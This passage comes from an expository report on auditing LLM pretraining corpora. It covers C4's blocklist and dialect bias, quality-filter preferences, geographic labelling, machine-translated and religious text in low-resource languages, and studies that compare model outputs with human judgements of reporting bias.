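Longer pages are more likely to contain a listed word, so the blocklist removed a larger share of the text than of the pages. The share of text matters more for a model because pretraining averages its loss over tokens.

Which website ranks first also depends on whether one counts pages or tokens. Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues (2023) ran sixteen analyses on ten corpora in *What's In My Big Data?* and found that the *New York Times* supplied the most pages to C4, while Google's patent site supplied the most tokens. More than a tenth of the patents in C4 came from offices that require a language other than English, and Google translates such patents by machine. C4 therefore contained machine-written text well before chatbots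 became popular.

Auditors must also decide whether to count copies. More than 60 per cent of the documents in a corpus called The Pile are duplicates, largely because its builders repeated some sources on purpose. A model trains on every copy, so auditors should include copies when measuring what it learned from, but not when measuring how many different things people wrote.

An error rate measured on one corpus may not apply to another. Elazar and colleagues searched for phone numbers by their pattern of digits and checked 100 matches from each corpus by hand. In C4, 92 per cent of the matches were real phone numbers, compared with only 7 per cent in the image captions of LAION-2B.

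### Where the pages come from

To estimate which countries C4 represents, Dodge and colleagues located the servers hosting 175,000 randomly chosen pages. Of these pages, 51.3 per cent were hosted in the United States. For every 10,000 pages on American servers, there were about 340 on servers in India, 10 in the Philippines, 6 in Pakistan and 3 in Nigeria, although each of these countries has tens of millions of English speakers. The Nigerian figure implies fewer than 30 pages in the whole sample. But a shop in Lagos may rent space on a server in Virginia, so these numbers probably understate how much text comes from Nigeria.

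A newer audit, *FineWeb-CLaR* (Al Ghussin, Gavaller and colleagues, 2026), found little agreement between the proxies for place. It covered FineWeb, an English corpus that Hugging Face built from Common Crawl, and FineWeb-2, its counterpart for other languages, which together hold 30.9 billion documents. The researchers looked for signs of a country in each page's web address, such as ".fr" or "/uk/", using a table of which country 1.3 million address patterns usually indicate. This gave a country for only 25.6 per cent of the documents.

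They then took 1,000 addresses from each level of confidence and compared their labels with the location of the server and with the country declared in the page's own code. Even at the highest level of confidence, the label matched the server's country for only 22 per cent of pages and the declared country for 41 per cent. For 14 per cent, all three proxies gave different countries. The proxies can differ without any of them being wrong, because "where" can refer to the subject, the intended readers or the machine. The researchers give the example of an Egyptian recipe in Arabic on a ".com" site that a French company hosts.

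An audit that assigns pages to countries by web address has its own selection bias, because the quarter of pages with a country label are not a random sample. The largest labelled group is 1.33 billion documents in British English, which puts Britain ahead of the United States. This is probably because many British sites use ".uk", while American sites mostly use ".com", which indicates no country.

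Another method uses what site owners say about themselves. Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024), in *AboutMe*, collected 10.3 million websites that had an "about" page. They used place names on those pages to assign a country to 63 per cent of the sites, whereas country codes in addresses would have covered about 10 per cent. The United States was the most common country, followed by the United Kingdom and India. They estimated that their labels were 91 per cent accurate. Some errors come from companies that mention the countries they ship to, and the method misses every site without an "about" page.

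Even documents correctly labelled by country can come from very few websites. Al Ghussin and colleagues examined 5,954 combinations of language and country that had at least 500 usable documents. In 34 per cent of them, a single web domain supplied more than half of the documents. In 83 combinations, every document came from one domain, typically a multilingual portal or a site full of machine translations. This problem is worst for languages with little text.

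Sampling can also make text seem to be missing. An earlier version of the same audit used only about a fiftieth of FineWeb's English documents, and the Caribbean appeared to have too little text on every cultural topic. The gap disappeared when the researchers used the full corpus, but their threshold was only 50 documents per topic and region, and the amount of text still differed more than 100-fold between regions.

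Labelling a corpus only by language hides differences between countries. The mix of topics in Indian English differed from that in American English by 0.071 on a scale from 0 to 1, while random halves of the same country's documents usually differed by less than 0.002. The automatic topic labels were poor. When two people agreed on which of 14 cultural categories a topic belonged to, the label matched theirs only 22 per cent of the time. The researchers therefore repeated the analysis 1,000 times with labels changed at random to reflect this error rate, and the differences between countries remained larger than chance would explain. The evidence that the countries differ is thus stronger than the evidence about how they differ.

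### When the pages appeared

Dodge and colleagues dated pages in C4 by their earliest copy in the Internet Archive, a nonprofit library of old web pages. From a sample of a million pages, they estimated that 92 per cent dated from 2011 to 2019. The archive had copies of only about 65 per cent of C4's pages, and it sometimes first saves a page months after the page appears. This method also dates the page rather than its text, so a Victorian novel put online in 2015 would count as text from 2015, though there is far less text from earlier centuries to put online.

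Corpora that span many years can change because the crawler changed. In *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026) divided three newer corpora by year: FineWeb-Edu (a selection of FineWeb's more educational pages), DCLM-Baseline (an open research corpus) and Nemotron-CC (from the chipmaker Nvidia). The mix of topics moved further from the 2013 mix in almost every later year, and documents became longer. The sharpest change came in 2017, when the number of distinct websites doubled in FineWeb-Edu and tripled in the other two. That year, Common Crawl added pages within two links of the million most popular sites. Anyone treating the corpora as a record of the web would mistake this crawling decision for a change in what people were writing.

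The year of the text affects what a model learns. When Thomas and colleagues trained a separate small model on each year's text, each model predicted text from nearby years best. The models also did worse on text from later years than on text from equally distant earlier ones. A corpus drawn mostly from one decade will therefore favour that decade's way of writing.

### Whose English the blocklist removed

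C4's blocklist removed pages in some dialects far more often than others. Dodge and colleagues identified dialects with a classifier that other researchers had built from 60 million tweets and the ethnic make-up of the places they came from. The blocklist removed 42 per cent of pages labelled as African American English, 32 per cent of those labelled as English associated with Hispanic Americans, and 6.2 per cent of those labelled as English associated with white Americans.

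When the researchers grouped 100,000 pages deleted by the blocklist according to their vocabulary, only 31 per cent fell into largely sexual groups. Other groups concerned medicine, law and politics. The blocklist was especially likely to remove pages that mentioned a sexual orientation. In a sample of 50 deleted pages mentioning "lesbian" or "gay", 22 per cent of those mentioning "lesbian" and 36 per cent of those mentioning "gay" were neither sexual nor offensive. Most of the sampled pages were therefore sexual or offensive, but the blocklist also removed discussions of subjects such as same-sex marriage.

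The dialect figures need more caution. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) asked three native speakers of African American Language (their term) to read 1,054 texts from C4 that the same classifier had picked out. The readers found features of the dialect in 45 per cent of the texts that the classifier gave a 50 to 60 per cent probability of being in the dialect, but in only 23 per cent of those it gave 90 per cent or more. Many of the misidentified texts were lists of search terms and names of musicians such as Lil Wayne.

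The 42 per cent is therefore not a reliable removal rate for the dialect itself. The classifier may have picked out hip hop lyrics, which the blocklist then deleted for swearing, but figures from Deas and colleagues suggest that this explains only a small part of the removals. They found that the blocklist removed 37 per cent of the pages with this label, and about 35 per cent after excluding pages that overlap with known lyrics. However, their collection of lyrics was incomplete, and nobody has measured the rate for pages that native speakers had confirmed as being in the dialect.

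Text in a dialect does not necessarily come from the people who speak it. In the filtered C4, the readers judged that 51 per cent of the texts they recognised as African American Language were unlikely to be by a native speaker. Most of those did not seem to be written by a person, and some others were from companies' social media accounts.

Deas and colleagues extended the count to newer corpora. The classifier applied its label to 0.07 per cent of documents in C4, 0.03 per cent in FineWeb, 0.01 per cent in DCLM-Baseline and 0.0009 per cent in FineWeb-Edu, which has one of the strictest filters. These shares are far below the proportion of Americans who are Black, but they are a poor measure of the share of Black authors because many speakers of the dialect use standard English when they write for the web.

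### What quality filters prefer

In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022), Gururangan, Card and colleagues rebuilt the quality filter that OpenAI used for GPT-3 (2020) to see whose writing scores highly. They trained a classifier to distinguish Wikipedia, books and pages popular on Reddit from random web pages, then used it to score 910,000 articles from the newspapers of 1,410 American high schools. School newspapers are useful for this comparison because their writers are of similar age and write in the same genre but come from different neighbourhoods.

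The score was the estimated probability that an article was "high quality". In a regression on 968 schools, those in entirely rural counties scored 6.9 percentage points lower than those in entirely urban ones, with the other factors held constant. Scores were 1 point higher where local home values were twice as high, and also where the share of adults with a degree was 17 points higher. A school in an entirely urban county, with home values four times as high and a share of graduates 34 points higher, would therefore score about 11 points higher than one in an entirely rural county. But all the factors together explained only 14 per cent of the variation between schools.

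Part of the gap may come from what students chose to write about. Opinion pieces about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher than pieces about food, and the regression on schools did not adjust for subject. If urban students write more about politics, their newspapers will score higher even if the writing is no better. Whatever the cause, such a filter would remove more of what rural students wrote. The researchers did not train a model on the filtered text, so the effect on a model is unknown from this study.

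The scores had little relation to other measures of quality. They did not differ detectably between articles from factually reliable and unreliable news sources. For 12,100 essays from an English test, the essay question predicted the score far better than the examiners' marks did. Pulitzer Prize-winning poetry and plays scored lower than fan fiction.

Lucy and colleagues compared ten quality and language filters on the websites they had collected. For most of the filters, they looked at which pages would remain if developers kept only the highest-scoring tenth, and which would be lost if they dropped the lowest-scoring tenth. If a filter's scores were unrelated to occupation, each of these tenths would contain 10 per cent of every occupation's pages. The table gives the role with the most extreme result for four quality filters.

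| Examples of good text | Most often in the top tenth | Most often in the bottom tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia, books and pages linked on Reddit | Correspondent, 38% | Home inspector, 33% |
| Pages linked on Reddit | Game developer, 43% | Home inspector, 31% |
| Pages that Wikipedia cites | Correspondent, 32% | Quilter, 25% |
| Wikipedia | Laureate, 35% | Wedding planner, 21% |

Topic usually affected these filters' scores more than geography or whether a site belonged to a person or an organisation. Pages by people in less prestigious occupations scored slightly lower, as expected. Contrary to expectations, individuals' pages generally scored higher than those of organisations, and a country's scores had no significant relationship with its gross domestic product.

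Language filters removed more text from Asia. Pages from Eastern Asia were 2.4 times as likely as pages from Northern Europe to fall in one filter's lowest-scoring group. These filters sometimes fail to recognise English that contains many names of products, people or places, and they give lower scores to pages that include a translation, even if the English is good. Asian pages still had the lowest scores after the researchers adjusted for topic and length.

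The examples used to train a filter only partly determine which text it keeps. Deas and colleagues tested 16 filters and found that 13 were more likely to keep mainstream English than African American Language. But two of the three exceptions had Wikipedia among their examples of good text. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) describes a classifier that learned to favour short documents because its good examples happened to be short. The paper also found that such filters work by discarding the worst text, and that the text they keep doesn't closely resemble the good examples.

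Quality filters do not reliably remove harmful text. In *What Are They Filtering Out?* (2025), a filter based on pages popular on Reddit removed 45 per cent of all sentences but only about 31 per cent of those that other tools had flagged as harmful.

### A few people write most of the text

A corpus contains far fewer voices than documents. OpenWebText, an open copy of the Reddit-linked pages that OpenAI used for GPT-2, draws on 311,000 web domains. Gururangan and colleagues found that 1 per cent of those domains supplied 75 per cent of the documents, with the BBC and the *Guardian* at the top.

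Authorship is just as concentrated within large sites. The Pew Research Center estimated in 2019 that the most active tenth of American adults on Twitter wrote 80 per cent of tweets by American adults. Sorin Matei and Brian Britt analysed Wikipedia's first ten years of edits and attributed 77 per cent of the content to 1 per cent of the editors.

Unequal posting skews a corpus if prolific writers differ from everyone else. Suppose 60 per cent of the most active tenth of users support some policy, against 40 per cent of the rest. Support among users is then 42 per cent. But if everyone's posts reflect their views and the active tenth writes 80 per cent of them, 56 per cent of posts will be in favour. A model trained on the posts learns the 56 per cent figure, even though most users don't support the policy. The users of a site also differ from the public, which adds further error.

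Auditors can seldom measure how the text in a web corpus is divided among authors, because most pages have no identifier linking them to other pages by the same person. Counting by domain is a rough substitute, since a newspaper with hundreds of reporters counts as one source and a person with three blogs counts as three.

### Refused and machine-written pages

C4 is a fixed set of web pages from 2019, but many of the pages' owners have since tried to keep AI developers out. In *Consent in Crisis* (2024), Shayne Longpre and colleagues examined the crawler rules and terms of service of some 14,000 web domains that had supplied C4 and two other corpora. Within a year, new rules in robots.txt files had put about 5 per cent of C4's tokens completely off limits, and at least 28 per cent of those from its largest and most actively maintained sources. Terms of service restricted crawling for 45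 per cent of C4.

The first two figures differ because much of C4 comes from small sites, which seldom change their rules for crawlers. If crawlers obey these rules, new corpora will lose proportionally more text from large professional publishers. A larger share of the remaining news text would then come from unreliable sources, since Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues found that misinformation sites rarely refuse AI crawlers. Developers can license some of the lost text, but outsiders usually can't tell how much they have licensed.

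Machines are also writing more of the pages. Thomas and colleagues ran a detector of AI-written text on FineWeb and Nemotron-CC. Its average score was flat until ChatGPT's release in late November 2022, then rose sharply. The frequency of four phrases associated with chatbots, including "delve" and "rich tapestry", followed the same pattern. The data in DCLM-Baseline ends too early for this comparison.

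This is good evidence of a rise but not of the share of pages that are AI-written. To estimate that share, one needs the detector's error rates. Suppose it flags 90 per cent of AI-written pages and 5 per cent of human ones. If it flags 22 per cent of a corpus, the true share s satisfies

0.9s + 0.05(1 − s) = 0.22,

so s is 20 per cent. If it wrongly flags 15 per cent of human pages instead, the same result implies only 9 per cent. These error rates may themselves change as newer models write differently and people pick up phrases from chatbots.

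An AI-written page also enters the corpus as though it were a new source. If a model has learned from the news that plane crashes are common and writes a thousand pages that reflect this, the next corpus will contain a thousand more documents with the same bias. Removing exact duplicates won't eliminate them.

### What open corpora reveal about closed models

Developers of the leading commercial models keep their corpora secret, so outsiders cannot audit them. Findings from open corpora still partly apply, because many closed models are also trained on Common Crawl. A blog that Common Crawl never fetched cannot reach a model through it, but a company may also run its own crawler, license archives, use its customers' conversations or generate text with another model.

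Developers give their sources different weights, so an auditor who has only a list of sources can tell what kinds of text a model might have been trained on but not how much each kind contributed. OpenAI disclosed the mixture for GPT-3, which Dodge and colleagues summarise as 60 per cent filtered Common Crawl, 22 per cent pages popular on Reddit, 16 per cent books and 3 per cent Wikipedia, with rounding.

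The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. This duty began in August 2025 for new models and will extend to older ones in August 2027. Using the European Commission's template, developers must name large public datasets, say whether they used licensed data, users' data or synthetic data, and list the top 10 per cent of the web domains they scraped, ranked by amount of content. Smaller companies may list fewer domains.

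If scraped text is as concentrated as OpenWebText, that list would cover well over 75 per cent of it. When a summary names a public corpus such as FineWeb, existing audits of that corpus are also relevant. But the template requires only broad ranges for the amount of text, and no list of individual works. A reader could learn that a developer had scraped a Nigerian newspaper, but not how many of its articles remained after filtering or how often the model trained on them.

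## Inspections of corpora in languages with little text

For many languages, an auditor first has to check whether the text in a corpus is in the right language. Mislabeling is worst for low-resource languages, which have little digital text no matter how many people speak them.

### Speakers and pages

English accounts for nearly half of the world's web addresses, according to *Inequalities in Use of and Exposure to Artificial Intelligence* (Mahler, Wang and Weber, 2026), written for the World Bank. W3Techs' *Historical trends in the usage statistics of content languages for websites* (2026) puts English at 49.5 per cent of websites in August 2026, followed by Spanish at 6.0 per cent and German at 5.9 per cent. Spanish has almost the same share as German, although it has several times as many native speakers.

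Common Crawl's software identifies up to three languages on each page, and Common Crawl publishes the share of pages, rather than sites, for which each language comes first. Keenable's *About 1.7 billion people speak a language that gets less than 0.1%*, an automatically generated compilation, gives these shares for the August 2026 crawl. Gujarati, with about 65.5 million native speakers, had 0.0127 per cent of pages, and Amharic, with about 35 million, had 0.0046 per cent. If that crawl was about as large as October's, it held one page for every 240 native speakers of Gujarati and one for every 350 of Amharic. In *FineWeb2*, Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2025) classified about 40 per cent of the documents from 96 earlier crawls as English. At that rate, English would have more than one page for every two of its roughly 1.5 billion native and second-language speakers.

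The 1.7 billion in Keenable's title is an estimate of how many people are native speakers of languages that each have less than 0.1 per cent of pages. It is rough because the compilation gives speaker numbers for only 7 of its 122 language labels. The page shares are also flawed, because Common Crawl's software recognises only 160 of the more than 7,000 languages people speak, so it must give pages in most languages the wrong label or none.

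Crawling mainly well-linked sites explains only part of the shortage of Gujarati text. Many Gujarati speakers write publicly in English and use Gujarati in private messages, which crawlers can't fetch.

### Reading a hundred lines of each corpus

Kreutzer, Caswell and colleagues (2021) recruited 51 volunteers for *Quality at a Glance* to read samples of up to 100 lines from each of 205 corpora. Each corpus was the part of a larger dataset that its builders had assigned to one language. The volunteers marked each line as usable or as containing one of several kinds of error. They were proficient in about 70 of the languages and used dictionaries and web searches for the rest.

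Two of the five datasets, OSCAR and mC4, contain monolingual text. The other three contain sentences paired with translations, so a usable line also needs a correct translation. The percentages below are averages that weight every language equally, except in the last column.

| Dataset | Corpora read | Usable | Wrong language | Not language | Wrong translation | Usable, weighted by corpus size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
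| CCAligned | 65 | 29% | 9% | 31% | 29% | 54% |
| ParaCrawl | 21 | 76% | 3% | 1% | 19% | 83% |
| WikiMatrix | 20 | 24% | 6% | 2% | 68% | 51% |
| OSCAR | 51 | 87% | 6% | 7% | – | 99% |
| mC4 | 48 | 72% | 16% | 11% | – | 93% |

In 87 of the 205 corpora, less than half of the sample was usable, and in 15 none of it was. Most of the 87 came from the datasets of translations. Among the 99 single-language corpora, which matter more for pretraining, 20 were less than half usable. Developers could miss the problem because a random line from mC4 will probably be in one of eight large languages, all of which have nearly perfect text (see the last column).

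The researchers deliberately read the smallest corpora, so these averages do not describe the datasets as a whole. They also told volunteers to be forgiving, so the usable shares are more likely too high than too low. Volunteers who did not know the language were fairly reliable. On a subset of CCAligned, they agreed with proficient speakers 79 per cent of the time about whether a line was usable.

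Wrong-language text is common in small corpora because even accurate software makes many mistakes when it searches for something rare. Suppose 10 pages in a million are in Hawaiian. A program that recognises all 10, but also labels one in 10,000 other pages as Hawaiian, will produce a corpus of 110 pages, only 9 per cent of it Hawaiian. Penedo and colleagues report that text from a larger related language sometimes makes up more than 90 per cent of a small language's corpus.

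Language-identification software can also confuse unrelated languages. Much of the text labelled Hawaiian in mC4 was Twi, a language of Ghana that the software had not been trained to recognise. A next-word predictor is usually trained without these labels, so it still learns Twi from a mislabelled Twi page. The labels do harm when developers use them to decide which text to repeat, because a developer who doubled the weight of "Hawaiian" would mostly be adding Twi.

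Stricter filtering also removes good text. When Kreutzer and colleagues applied a better language classifier to the worst CCAligned corpora, the median share of text in the right languages rose from 14 to 44 per cent, but the filter discarded more than three quarters of the good sentences.

### Scripture and religious magazines

Missionary organisations translate their texts into small languages to reach the speakers, while commercial publishers rarely have a reason to. One collection of Bibles covers more than 1,600 languages, according to *Pre-Trained Multilingual Sequence-to-Sequence Models* (2022), and for several of them the Bible is the only text researchers can match with a translation in another language.

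JW300, a corpus in 343 languages, comes from the website of the Jehovah's Witnesses, a Christian denomination. Most of its text is from the magazines *Watchtower* and *Awake!*. Azunre, Osei and colleagues (2021), in *Contextual Text Embeddings for Twi*, put its average size at about 100,000 sentence pairs per language pair.

Three collections built to train translation software show how much religious text can outweigh everything else. *Natural language processing for African languages* (2025) describes the collection for Yorùbá, a major language of Nigeria. *Limitations of Religious Data and the Importance of the Target Domain* (2025) covers the creole of Guinea-Bissau, and *Neural Machine Translation for Low-Resource Tangkhul–English* (2026) covers Tangkhul, which is spoken mainly in north-eastern India.

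| Language | Sentence pairs from the Bible | From Jehovah's Witnesses | From other sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yorùbá | 30,760 | 459,871 | 20,100 |
| Guinea-Bissau Creole | 29,876 | 7,099 | about 1,600 |
| Tangkhul | about 31,000 | – | about 7,200 |

These counts cover only translated sentences, so they don't measure all the text in each language. Yorùbá in particular has news sites and other writing that nobody has paired with English.

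*ParCourE* (2021) warns that the Bible's language may be outdated and that it covers few topics. The researchers who worked on Guinea-Bissau Creole found the Jehovah's Witnesses' texts less formal, with passages on money, transport, relationships and technology. But a magazine that discusses marriage to teach a doctrine gives a poor picture of what most speakers think about it. Lignos, Holley and colleagues add in *Toward More Meaningful Resources for Lower-resourced Languages* (2022) that the religion in the text may not be the one that most speakers practise.

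Researchers have since lost much of their access to JW300. Its distributor took it down after a copyright complaint. Masakhane, a network of researchers working on African languages, used the corpus until 2023, when lawyers advised that using it infringed copyright. According to *Modeling the Sacred* (2024), the Jehovah's Witnesses then refused Masakhane permission to use it.

### The same page in eight languages

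Thompson, Dhaliwal and colleagues (2024), in *A Shocking Amount of the Web is Machine Translated*, looked for sentences that appear on the web in several languages. They took pairs of matching sentences that other researchers had found in Common Crawl releases from 2017 to 2020 and merged the pairs into groups, so that "hello", "hola" and "olá" would form a group of three. The groups contained 6.4 billion sentences in 90 languages.

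Of these translated sentences, 57 per cent were in groups of three or more languages. Only 9.4 per cent of distinct English sentences had a translation in the collection, but text of this kind was much more common in smaller languages. The average group size was 8.6 for the ten languages with the least text and 4.0 for the ten with the most.

The text in the larger groups is of lower quality, which suggests that machines rather than people translated it. Sentence pairs from groups of eight or more languages scored 68.3 on average on an automatic measure of translation quality, compared with 74.5 for sentences that existed in only two languages. Thompson and colleagues conclude that machine translation makes up a large part of all web text in the smaller languages that translation software supports.

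The selection also affects subject matter. Linguists sorted 10,000 of the English sentences by topic. Conversation and opinion made up 22.5 per cent of sentences with one translation and 40.1 per cent of those that appeared in eight or more languages, while law and government fell from 7.2 to 4.8 per cent. When the researchers looked up 100 of the widely translated opinion sentences, most came from articles that took little expertise to write, such as one giving six tips for new boat owners. The articles seemed to have been written in English and were probably translated for advertising revenue.

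Scripture can't explain the pattern, even though the Bible also exists in many languages, because religion accounted for only 5.4 per cent of the most widely translated English sentences. A more serious problem is that the matching software favours machine translations over human ones, which probably inflated their share. The researchers also lacked total sentence counts for the 36 smallest languages, where the share of machine-translated text may be highest. Their data ends in early 2020, so it can't be used to measure how much text chatbots have added in these languages, as they have in English.

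### Encyclopedias that few speakers wrote

Wikipedia's volunteers write on every subject, but a program called Lsjbot generated most of the roughly six million articles in the edition in Cebuano, a language of the Philippines. The program, by the Swedish academic Sverker Johansson, filled in sentence templates from databases, mainly of species and places. These articles would give a model trained on them many place names but few sentence structures, and almost nothing about daily life in Cebu.

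Volunteers on four African-language editions of Wikipedia estimated that 40 to 60 per cent of the articles were uncorrected machine translations, according to MIT Technology Review's *How AI and Wikipedia have sent vulnerable languages into a doom spiral*. In 2025 Wikipedia's language committee agreed to close the Greenlandic edition at the request of its administrator, Kenneth Wehr, who had found that non-speakers had written nearly all of it. Translation software learns partly from Wikipedia, so its mistakes can end up in its own training data.

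Copying also affects Wikidata, the database of facts linked to Wikipedia. Lignos and colleagues found 25,222 names labelled as Inuktitut, a language that 35,000 to 40,000 people speak in the Canadian Arctic. Only 429 used the official Inuktitut syllabic script, and 97 per cent were identical to the English label, probably because bots had copied them.

### What a prompt in such a language conditions on

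A predictor that gets a prompt in a low-resource language has to work out, in effect, what kind of document it is continuing. Let s stand for the source of a document, such as scripture, a translated article or a local writer. The probability of a continuation y after a prompt x is then

P(y | x) = Σ P(s | x) × P(y | x, s),

where the sum runs over the sources. Suppose that 80 per cent of the text in some language is religious, 15 per cent consists of machine-translated articles, and local people wrote the remaining 5 per cent. A prompt that is equally likely in all three leaves these proportions unchanged, so the continuation will most often sound like a missionary publication.

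Suppose the prompt complains about a bus fare, and that such complaints are 20 times as common in the translated articles as in the religious text, and 100 times as common in local writing. Multiplying each share by these figures gives weights of 0.8 for religious text, 3 for translated articles and 5 for local writing. Local writing now accounts for 57 per cent of the probability, translated articles for 34 per cent and religious text for 9 per cent. Everyday detail in the prompt therefore helps a great deal, but about a third of the continuations will still follow articles written about another country's buses. If local people had written only 0.5 per cent of the text, local writing would account for about 12 per cent of the probability after the same prompt.

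A model trained on many languages may also carry over facts from English. It could answer a question in Twi about Accra using English articles about Ghana. The answer might be more accurate, but it would reflect the perspective of people who write about Ghana in English.

Direct tests of these effects are scarce. Azunre and colleagues trained several small models on Twi, mainly from JW300 and the Bible, and published one model's answers to two fill-in-the-blank sentences. For "This presented a difficult problem for ___", its five most likely answers included "Adam" and "Satan", along with "me", "him" and "the house". For a sentence about the speaker's father, none of the five was religious. The two names are unsurprising given the training text, but a small 2021 model's answers to two sentences can't show how common such answers are or whether current assistants give them. A better test would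 be to train otherwise identical models with and without the religious text, then ask Twi speakers to judge their continuations.

There is somewhat more evidence on translation quality. For 21 languages, Kreutzer and colleagues compared their audit with the scores of a translation model that other researchers had trained on two of the audited datasets and similar text. The scores had a rank correlation of 0.44 with the usable share of the text, 0.66 with the amount of text, and 0.73 with the product of the two. But large languages differ from small ones in many ways, so these correlations don't isolate the effect of bad text.

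### Newer collections

Penedo and colleagues built FineWeb-2 with filters adapted to each language, and the corpus covers 1,868 combinations of language and script. For 11 of the 14 languages tested, models trained on it did better than models trained on earlier multilingual datasets. All 14 had enough text and test questions for such a comparison, so the result is only weak evidence about languages with the least text.

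Those languages still have very little text. For 642 of the 1,868 combinations, the corpus has at most 100 documents. For 1,320, or about 70 per cent, more than half the documents come from sites related to the Bible or Wikipedia. The filters may be partly responsible, because the Bible was the only clean text available for training the language classifier in many languages, so it may fail to recognise informal writing in them.

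Common Crawl has asked speakers to help it find pages in languages other than English. By September 2025, 67 people had contributed over 4,700 addresses, according to Common Crawl's *Web Languages Needing Review by Native Speakers* (2025). That number is tiny compared with two billion pages, but the crawler can follow links from each address to others. Common Crawl has also worked with language communities on a test of language classifiers in 109 languages, which may reveal where the classifiers miss informal text.

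Small collections made by speakers can be more useful than large ones made automatically. Lignos and colleagues trained models to find names in news articles in seven African languages, using examples that Masakhane's speakers had labelled by hand. Adding automatically labelled text from Wikipedia lowered the average score by about half a point. Pooling the hand-labelled examples across ten languages raised the score in nine of them.

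In *Inuktitut AI technology still vital amidst global slowdown, Northern developers say* (Baker, 2026), developers of Inuktitut technology say it should remain community-owned to guard against malicious uses of AI. Text that a community keeps for its own tools may never reach a public corpus, even when it is the best record of how people speak.

Transcribing speech could add some of the everyday talk that religious text lacks, but speech recognition has the same bias toward religious language. In 2023 Meta extended it to more than 1,100 languages by training on recordings of people reading the New Testament. Such a system may make more mistakes transcribing a market conversation than a sermon, and someone must still record the conversation with the speakers' consent.

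### The case for using religious and translated text

Without religious and translated text, many languages would have almost no text to train on. Even a narrow source teaches spelling, grammar and common words. When Azunre and colleagues trained a simpler model on JW300 alone, its scores for how similar Twi words are in meaning had a correlation of 0.42 with people's judgements. Earlier researchers got 0.39 using the same method on the Bible and Twi Wikipedia. JW300, the larger collection, gave a slightly better result even though it was noisier and just as religious.

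Whether such text is good enough depends on the use. It can help a translation system with sentence structure, but it may lack the words needed to translate a clinic's opening hours. For Guinea-Bissau Creole, the researchers set aside 1,000 of their roughly 1,600 everyday sentences to test translation outside religion, which left about 600 for training.

The risk is greater when someone treats a fluent answer as the view of the people who speak the language. Kreutzer and colleagues warn that long lists of supported languages can create a false impression of progress. A model that learned Twi mainly from *Watchtower* may help a user draft a letter, but if asked what people in Kumasi think about divorce, it may give an answer that reflects the magazine's views more than theirs.

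## Models tested against human judgements and official statistics

Counts and audits describe what is in text, but a model may not reproduce it in the same proportions. To find out what models have learned, researchers compare the models' answers with separate measurements, such as people's ratings of what is common or government survey results. The earliest tests used models that are now obsolete, so their scores are only of historical interest. Their methods still matter because one of the tests measured the text, people's judgements and the models on the same questions.

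### Breathing and dying

In *Do Neural Language Models Overcome Reporting Bias?*, Shwartz and Choi (2020) used BERT, RoBERTa and OpenAI's GPT-2 to repeat Gordon and Van Durme's comparisons. They listed things that people do or undergo, from blinking to being murdered, and used American statistics to estimate how often each happens in a lifetime. They had the models complete sentences such as "The person is ___", and compared the models' scores for each verb with the estimates and with Google's counts of web text.

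The models gave some probability to every action, including those missing from the counts. Their estimates were closer to reality than the counts for blinking and eating, but not for thinking and breathing, and they overestimated how often people die by even more than the counts did. Overall, the raw counts were closer to the real frequencies. Shwartz and Choi measured the distance by Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical, and found 2.94 for the counts, 3.08 for RoBERTa and 3.77 for both BERT and GPT-2.

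Some errors resembled the training text. BERT was trained partly on Wikipedia, which has many biographies of dead people, and the verb it rated most likely after "The person is" was "killed". RoBERTa, whose training text also included web pages, overestimated the likelihood of newsworthy events such as arrests.

However, no good text predictor could have passed this test. People take hundreds of millions of breaths in a lifetime, so a model that matched the real frequencies would complete "The person is" with "breathing", "blinking" or "thinking" almost every time, and would predict text very badly. The test therefore involves the confusion of tasks that Wagner and Abend describe.

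Shwartz and Choi also tested whether models predict ordinary outcomes. After "The man turned on the faucet. As a result," one version of GPT-2 generated text about both water gushing out of the sink and the man's blood spraying everywhere. On a set of questions that offered two possible causes or effects of an event, the best model chose the more plausible one 61 per cent of the time, compared with 55 per cent for always picking the same option.

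They then tried the remedy that Gordon and Van Durme had proposed, which was to include sentences of the form "she crashed her car but wasn't hurt" in the scoring. This usually made the models less accurate, because the word "not" had little effect on their scores. One model rated it plausible that a cook ran out of onions and yet, for some reason, his eyes did not water.

### The colours of 521 objects

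Colour makes a cleaner test because researchers can both count colour words in text and ask people what colour things are. In Google's collection of scanned books, "green banana" is more than four times as common as "yellow banana". In *The World of an Octopus*, Paik, Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues (2021) asked people online to rate how often each of 521 common objects comes in each of 11 colours. They turned the ratings into shares that add up to 1, and rejected the work of anyone who rated spinach as less than half green.

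Writers name an object's colour least often when readers could guess it. In the scanned books, a colour word came before 5.6 per cent of mentions of objects with one typical colour, such as carrots, and 20.3 per cent of mentions of objects that can be any colour, such as shirts.

The researchers tested 14 models trained only on text, from the GPT-2, RoBERTa and ALBERT families. On average, the models' colour rankings correlated at 0.63 with the counts from books, but only at 0.40 to 0.43 with people's ratings, depending on the type of object. This is better evidence of inherited reporting bias than a low score alone, because the models' answers were closer to the text than to people's judgements.

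The ratings are more reliable for the order of the colours than for their exact shares. Raters chose 6.2 colours per object on average, and their ratings made carrots only 80 per cent orange. The counts are also imperfect, because they cover only colour words directly before the object and because the models were trained on other text.

Paik and colleagues also tested CLIP, an OpenAI model trained on images paired with captions. They trained a small classifier on each model's internal representations of 311 of the objects, then tested it on objects left out of its training. With CLIP, the classifier's answers had a correlation of 0.64 with people's ratings, compared with 0.55 for the best text-only model. Training on images therefore seems to have helped, even though captions also have a reporting bias.

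A year later, Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues (2022), in *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?*, repeated the test on much larger models. They used the prompt "It is known that most bananas have the color", either alone or after five examples with correct answers. The table shows some of their results for OpenAI's GPT-3 and Google's PaLM. The GPT-3 sizes are estimates from outside OpenAI.

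| Model (parameters) | Examples in prompt | Most typical colour correct | Correlation with people | Correlation with text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (350 million) | 0 | 18% | 0.16 | 0.49 |
| GPT-3 (175 billion) | 0 | 56% | 0.43 | 0.65 |
| PaLM (540 billion) | 0 | 43% | 0.46 | 0.66 |
| GPT-3 (350 million) | 5 | 21% | 0.25 | 0.42 |
| GPT-3 (175 billion) | 5 | 63% | 0.62 | 0.56 |
| PaLM (540 billion) | 5 | 65% | 0.66 | 0.60 |

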